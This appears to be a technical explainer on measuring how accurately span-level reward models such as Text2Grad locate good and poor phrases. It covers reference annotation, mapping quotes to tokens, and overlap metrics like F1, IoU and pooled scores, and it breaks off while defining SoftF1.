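# Measuring how well a reward model locates good and poor spans in text

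## What span-level feedback is and what is being measured

A reward model is a neural network that grades the output of another neural network. Developers use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluently learns which of its answers people prefer. The language model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. The reward model reads the prompt and the answer and returns a numerical score, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and training can only raise or lower the probability of particular tokens in particular contexts.

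Most reward models learn from comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The score applies to the whole answer, which makes it hard to teach the policy something specific. For example, if a sixty-word summary contains one false clause and the reward model gives it a low score, the training algorithm assigns that score to the last token and zero to every other token. In the simplest form of the update, the same score then multiplies the adjustment for all sixty words, so the false clause and the accurate text around it both become less likely.

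Learning still happens, because false clauses appear more often in low-scoring answers than in high-scoring ones, and the difference adds up over thousands of answers. But it is slow, since a binary reward or preference label carries only one bit of information per attempt, according to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (ICML 2026). Overall preferences also seem hard to learn. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on people's overall preferences between long answers, and it predicted the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs. A second model, which only had to predict which answer left out less information, was right in 70.9% of pairs.

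Span-level feedback attaches a judgement to a span, which is a continuous stretch of the answer defined by its start and end positions. Good spans are marked for a strength, poor spans are marked for a weakness, and unmarked text counts as neutral.

The historical starting point is the same paper by Wu and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to mark the erroneous spans in a model's answers to factual questions. Two workers marking the same answer had low agreement on exact boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence, or a part of one between commas, contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned rewards to fixed units: parts of sentences for irrelevant or repetitive text, sentences for factual errors, and the whole answer for missing information.

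### How Text2Grad turns a critique into a training signal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, dropped the fixed units and let a span start and end anywhere in the answer. Their method, Text2Grad, is the clearest current case of a reward model that quotes the passages it judges. (Token rewards can also come from elsewhere. Wu (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training Free Reward Attribution*, derives them from coarser rewards by a gradient-based calculation, with no quoted text.)

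GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first annotates the data. Given a prompt and an answer, it writes a critique, a short explanation of what is right and wrong with the answer, and then lists good and poor phrases from the answer. One of the three datasets, SLF5K, contains 5,000 Reddit posts with summaries. For this dataset, the instructions first lead GPT-4o through a series of questions, such as which key points of the post the summary misses and which of its phrases are weakest. GPT-4o may then list up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones, and the critique must support each choice. A good phrase captures the post's core meaning or key details. A poor phrase is inaccurate, redundant or badly worded, or takes space from something more important.

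The paper illustrates the output with a summary of a post about an unpublished novel. The critique is that the summary leaves out the worry that the manuscript may be rejected. The good spans include "200 page unpublished novel", and the poor spans include "first time author" and "finding a good editor".

GPT-4o is too expensive to call at every step of training, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4o's annotations. The input is the prompt and the answer, and the target is the critique and the two lists, all as ordinary text. The fine-tuned model is the reward model. It marks a phrase by writing it out again, and a program then has to find those words in the answer. It does not return positions or a score for the whole answer.

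The reward model is trained with next-token prediction, so it learns to assign high probability to the exact text that GPT-4o wrote. The training objective has no term for overlap between the phrases the model would quote and the phrases GPT-4o quoted. That overlap can only be determined by measuring it after training.

Next, the spans become numbers. Write $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens and $s_k$ for the $k$-th marked span. The token reward $\delta_t$ for the token at position $t$ is

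$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if token } t \text{ lies in a span } s_k \text{ with the label good,} \\ -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ lies in a span } s_k \text{ with the label poor,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All tokens in a span get the same value, regardless of the span's length or the fault's severity. If each word counts as one token (a real tokeniser may well split "unpublished"), the tokens in the summary of the novel post get the following values.

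| Text | Label | Words | Token reward per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 page unpublished novel | good | 4 | +1 |
| first time author | poor | 3 | −1 |
| finding a good editor | poor | 4 | −1 |
| all other words | neutral | the rest | 0 |

A case study on code in the same paper departs from this scheme by describing negative rewards for one faulty span and positive rewards for the rest of the program. The rule gives the rest of the program positive rewards only if the reward model also quotes it as good.

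The token rewards then weight the update of the policy:

$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy gives token $y_t$ probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ after the prompt and the preceding tokens. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives the direction of parameter change that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The sum $g$ is the direction for the whole answer. A token with reward +1 moves the parameters towards making that token more likely in its context, a token with −1 moves them towards making it less likely, and a token with 0 adds nothing to the sum. For the novel summary, four terms are added and seven are subtracted.

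This sum simplifies the actual training run. Wang and colleagues optimise the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the model. PPO replaces $\delta_t$ with the token's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected from that point on. The advantage adds the token's own reward to the rewards of later tokens, with declining weight, and subtracts the prediction of a separate value model. A further penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the initial model. A word with a zero in the table can therefore still change in probability, and a neutral word just before a poor span tends to become less likely.

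### Verdict, label and place

The output of such a reward model needs three separate checks: whether the verdict on the answer is right, whether each marked phrase has the right label, and whether the marks are in the right place. These are easy to confuse because the verdict, labels and positions all appear in the same output.

The verdict is the content of the critique. For the novel summary, a reader could check it by reading the post to see whether the writer worried about rejection and whether the summary leaves this out. Even if the critique is correct on both points, it concerns an omission, which has no position in the text. Wu and colleagues allowed their annotators to record missing information only against the whole answer. GPT-4o had to quote something for the complaint to reach the policy, and it quoted two phrases that are presumably less important than the missing fact. Another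 reader could agree with the entire critique and still choose different phrases to replace.

The label is the model's choice of good or poor for a phrase it has marked. A reward model could quote "first time author" with perfect boundaries but list it as a good span, and all three token rewards would then have the wrong sign. Labels also depend on what the annotator was asked to look for. In Text2Grad's prompt for code, GPT-4o has to point out segments that cause errors and segments that work but could be improved, and neither kind is a good span in the sense used for the summaries. Evaluators therefore have to define what the labels mean for each dataset before they can call a label wrong.

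A span's location is the set of words it covers. If the reference is "finding a good editor" and the reward model quotes "a good editor", the label is right but the span omits one of the four words. Such small errors matter because the spans are short. On the SLF5K summaries, Text2Grad's poor spans have a median length of six tokens, so a boundary that falls two tokens short loses a third of a typical span.

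Localisation concerns where a span is, but it also involves the span's label, because position and label together determine the token rewards. If a predicted poor span runs one word too far into neutral text, that word gets −1 instead of 0. If the extra word belongs to a good span, it gets −1 instead of +1, and the error is twice as large. A score based only on position would treat these two errors as equal. A prediction should therefore count as correct only when its position and label both match the reference spans, which people or a stronger model have marked for testing the reward model. Checking whether the verdict itself is right needs other tests, such as running the code or checking the facts.

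Published evaluations do not always keep these questions apart. Wang and colleagues had three annotators review 100 outputs from each dataset. The annotators assessed the quality of the critique and, separately, whether the spans were correct and the critique justified them, but the paper gives only one agreement figure per dataset. For UltraFeedback, a collection of open-ended questions and answers, that figure is 82%, while the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had placed in poor spans. Both figures can be right, because a person who sees a sensible phrase next to a critique that explains it has good reason to approve, even if the reward model missed other phrases. The 82% is therefore evidence that the marks are plausible, but it does not measure localisation.

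Measuring localisation starts with deciding who marks the reference spans and under what definitions, and then finding the exact position of every quoted phrase in the answer. An error at this stage later looks like an error of the reward model. The next step is to score the overlap both by token and by span, since the two counts can disagree about the same predictions. The score should then be compared with what guesswork, other systems and people achieve on comparable material, because 0.4 could be poor in one task and close to human agreement in another. These steps should come before tracing misplaced boundaries into the token rewards and advantages, and before running experiments to check whether a policy trains better when the reward model marks the right words.

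## Preparing the reference spans and finding each span in the text

Reference spans come from people or from a stronger language model, and what an unmarked word means depends on the instructions they received.

GPT-4o marked the reference spans for Text2Grad, and Wang and colleagues gave it different instructions for each dataset. The limit of two good and two poor phrases applied only to the summaries. For the open questions in UltraFeedback, GPT-4o had to select "only the most essential and impactful phrases". For code, it received the program with its test results, including the error output if a test failed, and had to identify any segment that caused an error. Of these instructions, the ones for code are the closest to a request for a complete list. When a test fails, GPT-4o can also call a segment faulty for a reason that does not depend on taste.

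CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people mark the spans. The annotators read long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to demanding questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. In a pilot, three annotators marked 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then read pairs of answers, highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, ticked the reasons that applied, and then chose the better answer in each pair.

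The guidelines did not set a number of spans. Under the guidelines, annotators were supposed to decide how much text to highlight by imagining that they were pointing out the problem to another person, who should be able to check it as quickly as possible. The whole procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for only choosing the better answer.

These annotations are very different from GPT-4o's. Across 277 answers, people marked an average of 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked spans per answer. Their spans average roughly 80 words, based on the published totals of 1,448 spans and about 115,000 highlighted words, while the median poor span in Text2Grad's summaries has six tokens. Longer answers probably explain part of the gap. But a reward model trained on one kind of annotation would score badly against the other because of span size alone, whatever it had learned about quality.

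### Unmarked text is not always neutral

GPT-4o only had to pick highlights in the summaries and open questions, and CH-Wang's annotators did not have to judge every word either. Suppose a summary contains three weak phrases. GPT-4o lists "first time author" and "finding a good editor", and the reward model lists "finding a good editor" and "really hoping it works out". The comparison counts "really hoping it works out" as a mistake, although GPT-4o might also have called it poor if it could have listed a third phrase. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly note that their annotators rarely agreed on exact spans, but that a person who leaves a passage unmarked may still endorse someone else's mark on it.

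Text2Grad provides some evidence of how much this matters. Its span annotations for the summaries covered about 30% of the tokens. A comparison run that labelled each token separately marked about 70% of them as good or poor. Most of those labels fell on verbs and function words, and Wang and colleagues regard them as noise. They are probably right about words like "of" and "the", but the difference suggests that many zeros in the reference only mean that GPT-4o did not select the word.

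A reference that marks only selected spans tests whether the reward model picks the same highlights as the annotator. This is a reasonable test if the purpose is to imitate GPT-4o cheaply, because a reward model that picks other phrases will train the policy on other words. It is a poor test of whether each phrase the model marks deserves its label. To check this, an evaluator can have annotators accept or reject each predicted span that falls outside the reference. The evaluator should mix in random phrases of similar length without telling the annotators which ones they are. People readily approve plausible phrases, so the approval rate for the random ones is needed as a baseline.

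The alternative is to request every fault from the start, as researchers do when they evaluate translations. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had three commercial language models list all errors in a translation, including omissions. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which classifies translation errors by type and severity. With such instructions, unmarked text should contain no errors.

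The models reported fewer errors as the text got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of error annotations for an average document. When the researchers split the same documents into segments of one or a few sentences and joined the lists of errors, they got about 1,000 tokens. So even an annotator told to mark everything can leave much of a long answer unexamined. Domhan and Zhu largely removed the effect by showing the model the full document but having it evaluate one sentence at a time. This method cannot penalise a translation for omitting an entire sentence, because there is no translated sentence to evaluate.

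| Material | Annotator | What to mark | Limit | Meaning of unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | GPT-4o | phrases that greatly help or noticeably harm the summary | two good, two poor | not selected |
| Open questions | GPT-4o | the most essential phrases | no number given | not selected |
| Code | GPT-4o with test results | segments that cause errors or could be better | none | no problem found |
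| Long answers about a document | people | anything they liked or disliked | none | not selected |
| Translations | Claude and GPT-4o models | every error | none | no error found, less reliable in long texts |

### Turning a quote into tokens

A highlighting tool can record the start and end of a span directly. For phrases that a model has quoted, Wang and colleagues find the exact quote in the answer, record the interval of characters it occupies, and convert that interval into the policy's tokens. GPT-4o and Llama split text into tokens differently, but character positions are the same for both.

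For example, the sentence "The author is finding a good editor." contains the quote "finding a good editor". If characters are counted from zero, the quote starts at 14 and ends just before 35. Many tokenisers attach the space before a word to that word, which gives the following tokens.

| Token | Characters (end not included) | In the span 14–35? |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0–3 | no |
| " author" | 3–10 | no |
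| " is" | 10–13 | no |
| " finding" | 13–21 | yes, apart from the space |
| " a" | 21–23 | yes |
| " good" | 23–28 | yes |
| " editor" | 28–35 | yes |
| "." | 35–36 | no |

If the quote is a poor span, four tokens should get −1. A program that accepts only tokens entirely inside the interval would drop " finding", because its leading space is one character before the interval starts. It would lose the first word of nearly every span this way. The program should ignore spaces at the edge of a token when checking whether the token is inside the interval.

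In the last of their three steps, Wang and colleagues tokenise the interval again with the policy's tokeniser. This can go wrong because the same characters can form different tokens. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) give the example of a model that writes "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo", although a tokeniser would turn the whole word into a single token. Training has to assign rewards to the tokens the policy wrote, so it is safer to keep those tokens, add up their lengths to get each token's character range, and look up which ranges the quote covers.

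### Quotes that the program cannot find

The program cannot convert a quote into tokens if the quoted words do not occur in the answer. Wang and colleagues report that this happened with 0.93% of spans for code, 1.30% for summaries and 2.47% for open questions. They give these rates as a check on the annotation pipeline, in which GPT-4o quotes the spans, and give no separate rates for the fine-tuned Llama model that quotes spans while the policy trains.

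A low unmatched rate shows that the model copied its phrases accurately, but not that it chose the right phrases or that the program found the right place for them. A model that quoted only the word "the" would have an unmatched rate close to zero. An empty quote can also count as found. Domhan and Zhu's prompt uses an empty quote for omissions, and a standard string search will usually place it at position 0.

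Before training the reward model, Wang and colleagues removed or re-annotated cases where they could not find a quote. Removal could bias the reference, because the failures may not be random. Semin and colleagues note that language models tend to correct a text while copying it. They fix typos, change capital letters and even replace false statements with true ones. These faults are often why a phrase is poor. If an answer contains "you will recieve a refund" and GPT-4o quotes "you will receive a refund", the search fails, and removing the case drops a poor span from the reference. Evaluators should therefore report the share of unmatched quotes separately for good and poor spans.

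Some failures are easy to repair. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, the text contains the place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and Llama-3.3-70B quotes it as "Saint-Gaudens". A program can ignore spacing during the search if it keeps track of the original positions. It can handle differences in capitalization or quotation mark style the same way.

Real paraphrases are harder to locate. When there is no exact match, fuzzy matching accepts the most similar passage, which may be the wrong one. Suppose the quote is "the refund takes five days", and the answer contains both "the refund takes nine days" and "the transfer takes five days". Each differs from the quote by one word, so only the critique can show which passage the model was paraphrasing.

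Semin and colleagues propose LogitMatch, which prevents inexact quotes by restricting the tokens that the model can write inside a quote. The first token must occur in the source text, and each later token must continue the passage from there until the model closes the quote. LogitMatch improved results on two tasks whose texts had unusual spacing. It needs the model's token probabilities, so it would suit a reward model built on Llama, but not GPT-4o used through an ordinary interface. It also brings the unmatched rate close to zero by design, so that rate no longer measures how well the model copies.

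When the reward model under test produces a quote that cannot be matched to the text, the evaluator should count it as an error. In Domhan and Zhu's scoring, such a quote lowers the share of marked text that is right but does not change the share of reference text that the model found. If the evaluator dropped these quotes instead, a reward model could invent phrases without lowering its score.

### Phrases that occur more than once

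An exact match can still put a span in the wrong place. In one example from Domhan and Zhu's prompt, a German translation of a message to a customer contains the word "wäre" twice. The annotation marks "wäre" as an error that should be "bin" ("am"). A reader can tell that this refers to the second "wäre", because only that one has "ich" ("I") as its subject, but an ordinary string search returns the first. A short quote can also match part of a longer word, as "the" does in "other".

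Phrases repeat within a text often enough to affect a score. Domhan and Zhu found that 86.37% of the error spans from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, were unique in the translation. They measured this on English–German texts that each combined five documents, so shorter answers would probably contain fewer repeats. When a phrase repeats, their program picks the occurrence that overlaps most with the reference, excluding any that another predicted span already occupies.

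Domhan and Zhu call this choice optimistic but argue that it is fair because they apply it to all models. But a model can benefit more if it quotes single common words, which give the program many places to choose from, than if it quotes long phrases, which usually occur only once. The absolute score is also too high whenever the program picks a different occurrence from the one the model was quoting.

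Using this rule to test a reward model has a further problem. The rule needs reference spans, which are not available while the policy trains, so the training program has to choose an occurrence in some other way. If it takes the first occurrence, the reward goes there. A test of the training signal should use the same rule as the training program. Wang and colleagues do not specify which occurrence their program takes. An evaluator who does not know the rule can score the predictions with both the first and the most favourable occurrence and report the two results as a range.

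It is better for the model to remove the ambiguity when it writes its quotes, for example by adding an occurrence number (2 for the second "wäre"). Semin and colleagues tested this on random sequences of about 100 English words, in which a model had to find only the occurrences of a pattern that met a condition. Adding the number improved the overlap score by roughly 30 to 50 points out of 100. It had no clear benefit for named entities or translation errors, where most spans were unique.

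An occurrence number also relies on the model counting correctly, which language models often fail to do. Semin and colleagues got the most consistent results across tasks by having the model copy the whole text and put tags around the spans. The tags show which occurrence the model means, but this method takes many more tokens and requires the model to copy the text exactly.

### Cut tokens and conflicting labels

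A quote can also begin or end in the middle of a token. A search for "published novel" will find a match in "unpublished novel", but the match starts two characters into the first word. If "unpublished" is a single token, the program needs a rule for whether to include that token in the span. The same can happen with punctuation in code, where a quote might end in `lst[0]` while the tokeniser treats `]:` as one token.

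Wang and colleagues give zero reward to the text affected by such a mismatch. This is cautious, because a zero reward cannot push the policy in the wrong direction, but it shortens the span. Including every token that overlaps the interval preserves the whole span but sometimes rewards or penalises a few extra characters. Either rule works in a test if the evaluator applies it to both the reference and the predictions. Otherwise, two identical quotes could produce different token rewards.

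When a good span and a poor span overlap, the words they share get conflicting labels. CH-Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to mark such overlaps, because a person can like the content of a passage but dislike its style. Text2Grad, however, assigns only one value to each token. Suppose "200 page unpublished novel" is good and "unpublished novel by a first time author" is poor. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode processes the spans one by one, so a later label overwrites an earlier one. The annotation format for summaries lists good spans first, so a program that follows this order would give "unpublished novel" −1. If the poor spans came first, it would give those words +1.

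An evaluator can avoid this by storing good and poor spans separately and comparing each set with its counterpart in the reference. Computing token rewards still requires a rule for tokens that fall in both a good and a poor span. Setting those tokens to zero makes the result independent of the order in which the spans are processed, but it also makes them look the same as tokens that nobody marked.

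### What to fix before scoring

1. Define good and poor for each dataset, and record whether the annotator had to mark everything or only highlights.
2. Keep the answer exactly as the policy wrote it. Even removing a double space shifts every later position.
3. Store each reference span as a start, an end and a label, and state whether the end position is included.
4. Choose a rule for repeated phrases that does not consult the reference, preferably the one used in training.
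5. Report unmatched quotes separately for the reference and the predictions, and for good and poor spans. Count unmatched predictions as errors.
6. Apply the same rules for cut tokens and conflicting labels to the reference and the predictions.
7. Print a sample of converted spans in context and read them next to their critiques. A shift of one token is easy to see there and hard to detect in an average.

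## Scoring overlap token by token

After the conversion, every token in an answer has two labels, one from the reference spans and one from the predicted spans. Each label is good, poor or neutral. The most direct test of localisation is to count the tokens whose two labels match.

An evaluator should do the counting separately for good and poor. For the poor label, the tokens inside reference poor spans form one set and the tokens inside predicted poor spans form another. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translations with marked errors, defines such a set as the union of all positions that the spans cover, so a token in two overlapping spans counts only once. Comparing the two sets gives three numbers:

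- true positives (TP): tokens in both sets
- false positives (FP): tokens that only the reward model marked
- false negatives (FN): tokens that only the reference marks

The four common measures combine these numbers in different ways:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

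Precision is the share of marked tokens that are right, and recall is the share of reference tokens that the model found. *SiniticMTError* compares spans by precision alone. This is risky because a model that marked only one obviously bad word per answer could have a precision close to 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of tokens in both the marked and reference sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

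The same formulas work for characters. If the reference is "finding a good editor" and the model quotes "a good editor", recall is 0.75 in words but only 0.62 in characters, because the missing word is long. Character scores are convenient for comparing systems because they do not depend on a tokeniser. The policy's own tokens are a better unit for testing a training signal, since a token's length does not affect its reward.

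### A 40-token example

In an example answer of 40 tokens, the reference has poor spans at tokens 11–18 and 36–38 and a good span at 22–29. The reward model predicts a poor span at 14–23 and a good span at 24–29.

| Tokens | Reference | Predicted | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | neutral | neutral | 10 |
| 11–13 | poor | neutral | 3 |
| 14–18 | poor | poor | 5 |
| 19–21 | neutral | poor | 3 |
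| 22–23 | good | poor | 2 |
| 24–29 | good | good | 6 |
| 30–35 | neutral | neutral | 6 |
| 36–38 | poor | neutral | 3 |
| 39–40 | neutral | neutral | 2 |

The model's poor span starts three tokens late and ends five tokens late, running through neutral text into the good span. The model completely misses the short poor span near the end. The scores are as follows.

| Label | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
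|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| good | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The average of the two F1 scores, 0.67, doesn't show that the model found fewer than half of the poor tokens. Tokens 22 and 23 appear in both rows, as false positives for poor and false negatives for good. Within the poor row, they count the same as the three neutral tokens that the model wrongly marked, even though the model gave them −1 instead of +1. The number of tokens given the opposite label, two in this example, is therefore worth reporting separately.

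A simpler measure is three-way accuracy, the share of all tokens with the right label. The model is right on 29 of 40 tokens, or 72.5%. This looks much better than a poor-span F1 of 0.48, but 18 of the 29 correct tokens are neutral in both columns. A model that labeled every token neutral would score 52.5%.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as marks become rarer. *How Can I Improve?* (Lin, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback for people learning to tutor. Experts had marked two kinds of praise in the tutors' replies to a student, and 77.7% of the tokens belonged to neither. A prediction that marks nothing would therefore be 77.7% accurate. Precision, recall, F1 and IoU exclude tokens that are unmarked in both the prediction and the experts' annotation, so these tokens cannot raise the scores.

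### Why F1 and IoU give different numbers

F1 counts the overlap twice and IoU counts it once, so IoU is lower unless both are 0 or 1. Dividing F1 by 2 − F1 turns one into the other:

$$\frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,(2\,TP + FP + FN) - 2\,TP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} = \text{IoU}$$

For the poor label in the example, the IoU is 0.476 / 1.524 = 0.31. An F1 of 0.67 corresponds to an IoU of 0.50, and an F1 of 0.50 to an IoU of 0.33. A reader who compares one paper's IoU with another paper's F1 has to convert one to the other first.

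IoU always rises when F1 rises, so they rank any two predictions for the same answer the same way. But they can rank averages over several answers differently. For example, if one model gets F1 scores of 1.0 and 0.0 on two answers and another gets 0.6 on both, the second has the higher mean F1 (0.60 against 0.50) but the lower mean IoU (0.43 against 0.50). The formula for converting between F1 and IoU also doesn't hold for these averages, so an evaluator needs the individual scores or the pooled counts to convert them.

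### Discounting extra words

F1 and IoU treat an extra word and a missing word as equally bad. Lin and colleagues thought this was wrong for their purpose. Their system highlights praise for a student's effort, which tutors should give more often, and praise for the outcome, such as "Good job", which is usually less helpful. In "John, you are making a really great effort", a highlight with a few extra words still shows the tutor what was good. A highlight on "great" alone does not show which kind of praise it is. They therefore multiplied the false positives by a factor α:

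$$\text{modified IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP + FN}$$

With α = 1 this is ordinary IoU, and with α = 0 there is no penalty for extra words. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.2, "based on our observation of expert annotations". In a follow-up paper, *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that five extra words are then penalized as much as one missing word. Their annotators had to mark the fewest words that still expressed the praise, so a missing word was likely to be important.

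Lin and colleagues checked modified IoU against human ratings. Two coders who had not made the reference annotations saw highlights from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the experts in random order. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether the highlighted text gave enough information to identify the praise. For effort-based praise, the modified IoU of the two GPT models' highlights correlated positively with each coder's ratings and with the average of the two coders' ratings (p < 0.01).

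This gives limited support to the measure for tutor feedback. The p-value makes a chance correlation unlikely, but it doesn't show close agreement. The rating question also favours longer highlights, because extra words rarely remove information. The analysis correlated the ratings only with modified IoU, so F1 or ordinary IoU might have done just as well. For one reply, "Great job, Kevin! I can tell how hard you worked to get there", the coders' ratings and the measure ranked the models in opposite orders. Both coders gave GPT-3.5's effort highlight the top rating and GPT-4's a lower one, while modified IoU was 0.53 for GPT-3.5 and 1.00 for GPT-4.

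For a reward model, the discount is hard to justify. In the 40-token example, the predicted poor span has a modified IoU of 5 / (5 + 1 + 6) = 0.42. If the model had marked the entire answer as poor, it would have 11 true positives, 29 false positives and no false negatives, for a score of 0.65. This useless prediction scores higher because each of the 29 extra tokens counts only a fifth as much as a missing one. A person can ignore extra words in a highlight, but the training algorithm would give all 29 tokens a reward of −1. F1 ranks the two predictions correctly, but only narrowly (0.48 against 0.43).

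Xu and colleagues also report the F2 score, a variant of F1 that weights a missing token four times as heavily as an extra one. The all-poor prediction scores 0.65 on F2 as well. They report F2, ordinary IoU and modified IoU together, and the results do not always agree. When they used GPT-4o to expand a training set from 13 replies to 26, modified IoU for outcome-based praise rose from 0.623 to 0.651, while IoU fell from 0.597 to 0.589. Both changes are small compared with the standard errors, so neither is good evidence about the larger training set. But a paper that reported only one of these measures could have described the result as a gain or a loss, depending on which it used.

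### Half credit for the wrong severity

Scoring translation errors has a different complication, because annotators also label each error as major or minor. In 2025, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a competition for systems that mark such errors, and scored them with a character-level F1 that gave half credit for the right place but the wrong severity (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to compare two human annotators.

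To calculate it, give each character a credit of 1 if both sides mark it with the same severity, 0.5 if both mark it with different severities, and 0 otherwise. The total credit $C$ replaces the true positives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{|\text{predicted characters}| + |\text{reference characters}|}$$

Suppose the reference marks 20 characters as a major error. The system marks the same 20 characters but labels 12 of them major and 8 minor. The 8 characters with the wrong severity earn half credit, so the total credit is 12 + 4 = 16 and F1 is 32 / 40 = 0.80. Without severities, F1 would be 1.00. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) reports scores with and without severity to allow this kind of comparison. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports both, to see whether the ranking of the systems depends on whether severity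 is counted.

Half credit makes sense for severity because a minor error is still an error, but it would be a mistake to extend it to confusions between good and poor. A reward model that found every boundary but swapped all the labels would get an F1 of 0.50, slightly more than the poor-span score in the 40-token example, even though every token reward would have the wrong sign. Text2Grad has no severity levels, so ordinary F1 for each label is enough. If a reward model did give larger penalties for worse faults, partial credit could be reasonable within the poor label, preferably based on the actual difference in reward.

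### Pooling tokens or averaging answers

Two common methods give a single F1 score for a whole test set. Pooling, or micro-averaging, adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all answers and calculates F1 once from the totals. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each answer and takes the mean.

The choice between pooling and averaging can greatly change how systems rank. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) ranked 13 systems that mark translation errors, using the same predictions and reference for both methods. Under WMT's 2025 measure, the language model Qwen3 235b came first with pooling and twelfth with averaging, while the competition entry AutoLQA41 came eleventh with pooling and first with averaging.

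Perrella and colleagues suspect that averaging favours systems that mark little. In the translation test sets they used, between 18.9% and 77% of the translations have no marked errors. By the usual convention, a system gets an F1 of 1 on such a translation if it marks nothing, and 0 if it marks anything. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation evaluators, uses pooled scores because averaging can overstate the performance of systems with low recall.

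For example, suppose that six of ten answers have no poor spans in the reference and the other four have ten poor tokens each. Model A marks nothing. Model B marks ten tokens in each of the four faulty answers, eight of them correctly, and two tokens in each of four of the six clean answers.

| Model | Mean F1 per answer | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, marks nothing | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B, finds most poor tokens | 0.52 | 0.73 |

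Averaging scores across answers favors a model that would never give the policy a negative reward, so pooling tokens across answers is the better default for a reward model. However, long annotations can dominate the pooled score. If one answer has 90 poor tokens and nine others have 5 each, a model that finds only those 90 has a pooled recall of 0.67, even though it misses every poor token in the other nine answers. Reporting the mean F1 over only the answers that have a reference span with the label being scored also helps.

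Perrella and colleagues have a related objection to character counts, which is that a long error span has more influence than a short one even if the error is no more serious. For this year's competition, WMT (2026) has adopted their alternative, which first matches whole spans and then gives each pair credit for its overlap. Their argument is convincing for translation quality, but in Text2Grad a ten-token span receives ten token rewards and a two-token span only two, so a token count reflects how much of the training signal is right.

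### Answers with nothing to mark

Precision requires dividing by zero when the model marks no tokens, as does recall when the reference marks none, so the evaluator has to choose a value. If the reference has a poor span and the model marks nothing, Perrella and colleagues set precision to 1, since the model marked nothing incorrectly. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0. F1 is 0 either way, because recall is 0, but the mean precision over a test set can differ a lot.

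Scoring each label separately makes empty sets more common. Of the 129 tutor replies in the study by Lin and colleagues, 59 contained only effort-based praise and 17 contained no praise, so 76 had no outcome-based praise. Lin and colleagues give a score of 1 when both sets are empty. If this rule applies to each kind of praise separately, a model that never marked outcome-based praise would average 0.59 over the full dataset. Pooling avoids this, but it gives a model no credit for correctly leaving an answer unmarked.

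Lyu and colleagues point out another defect of F1, which is 0 whenever the model's spans and the reference spans share no characters, regardless of how much the model marked. If the reference is empty, one stray character scores the same as a wrong span covering half the text. If the reference has a span and the model marks a different place, the score is 0 whether the model misses by one character or by a hundred.

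This affected their method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a language model produces many candidate annotations of the same translation and a program selects the one most similar to the others on average. With F1 as the similarity measure, every non-empty candidate scores 0 against an empty annotation, whether it marks a small error or a large one, so empty annotations cannot help the program choose between such candidates.

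Their remedy, SoftF1, measures how far apart two annotations are. It represents each annotation as a list of numbers, one per character: 1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor error and 0 for unmarked text. Write $v_p$ for the predicted list, $v_r$ for the reference list and $L$ for the length of the text. The expression $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a list. Then

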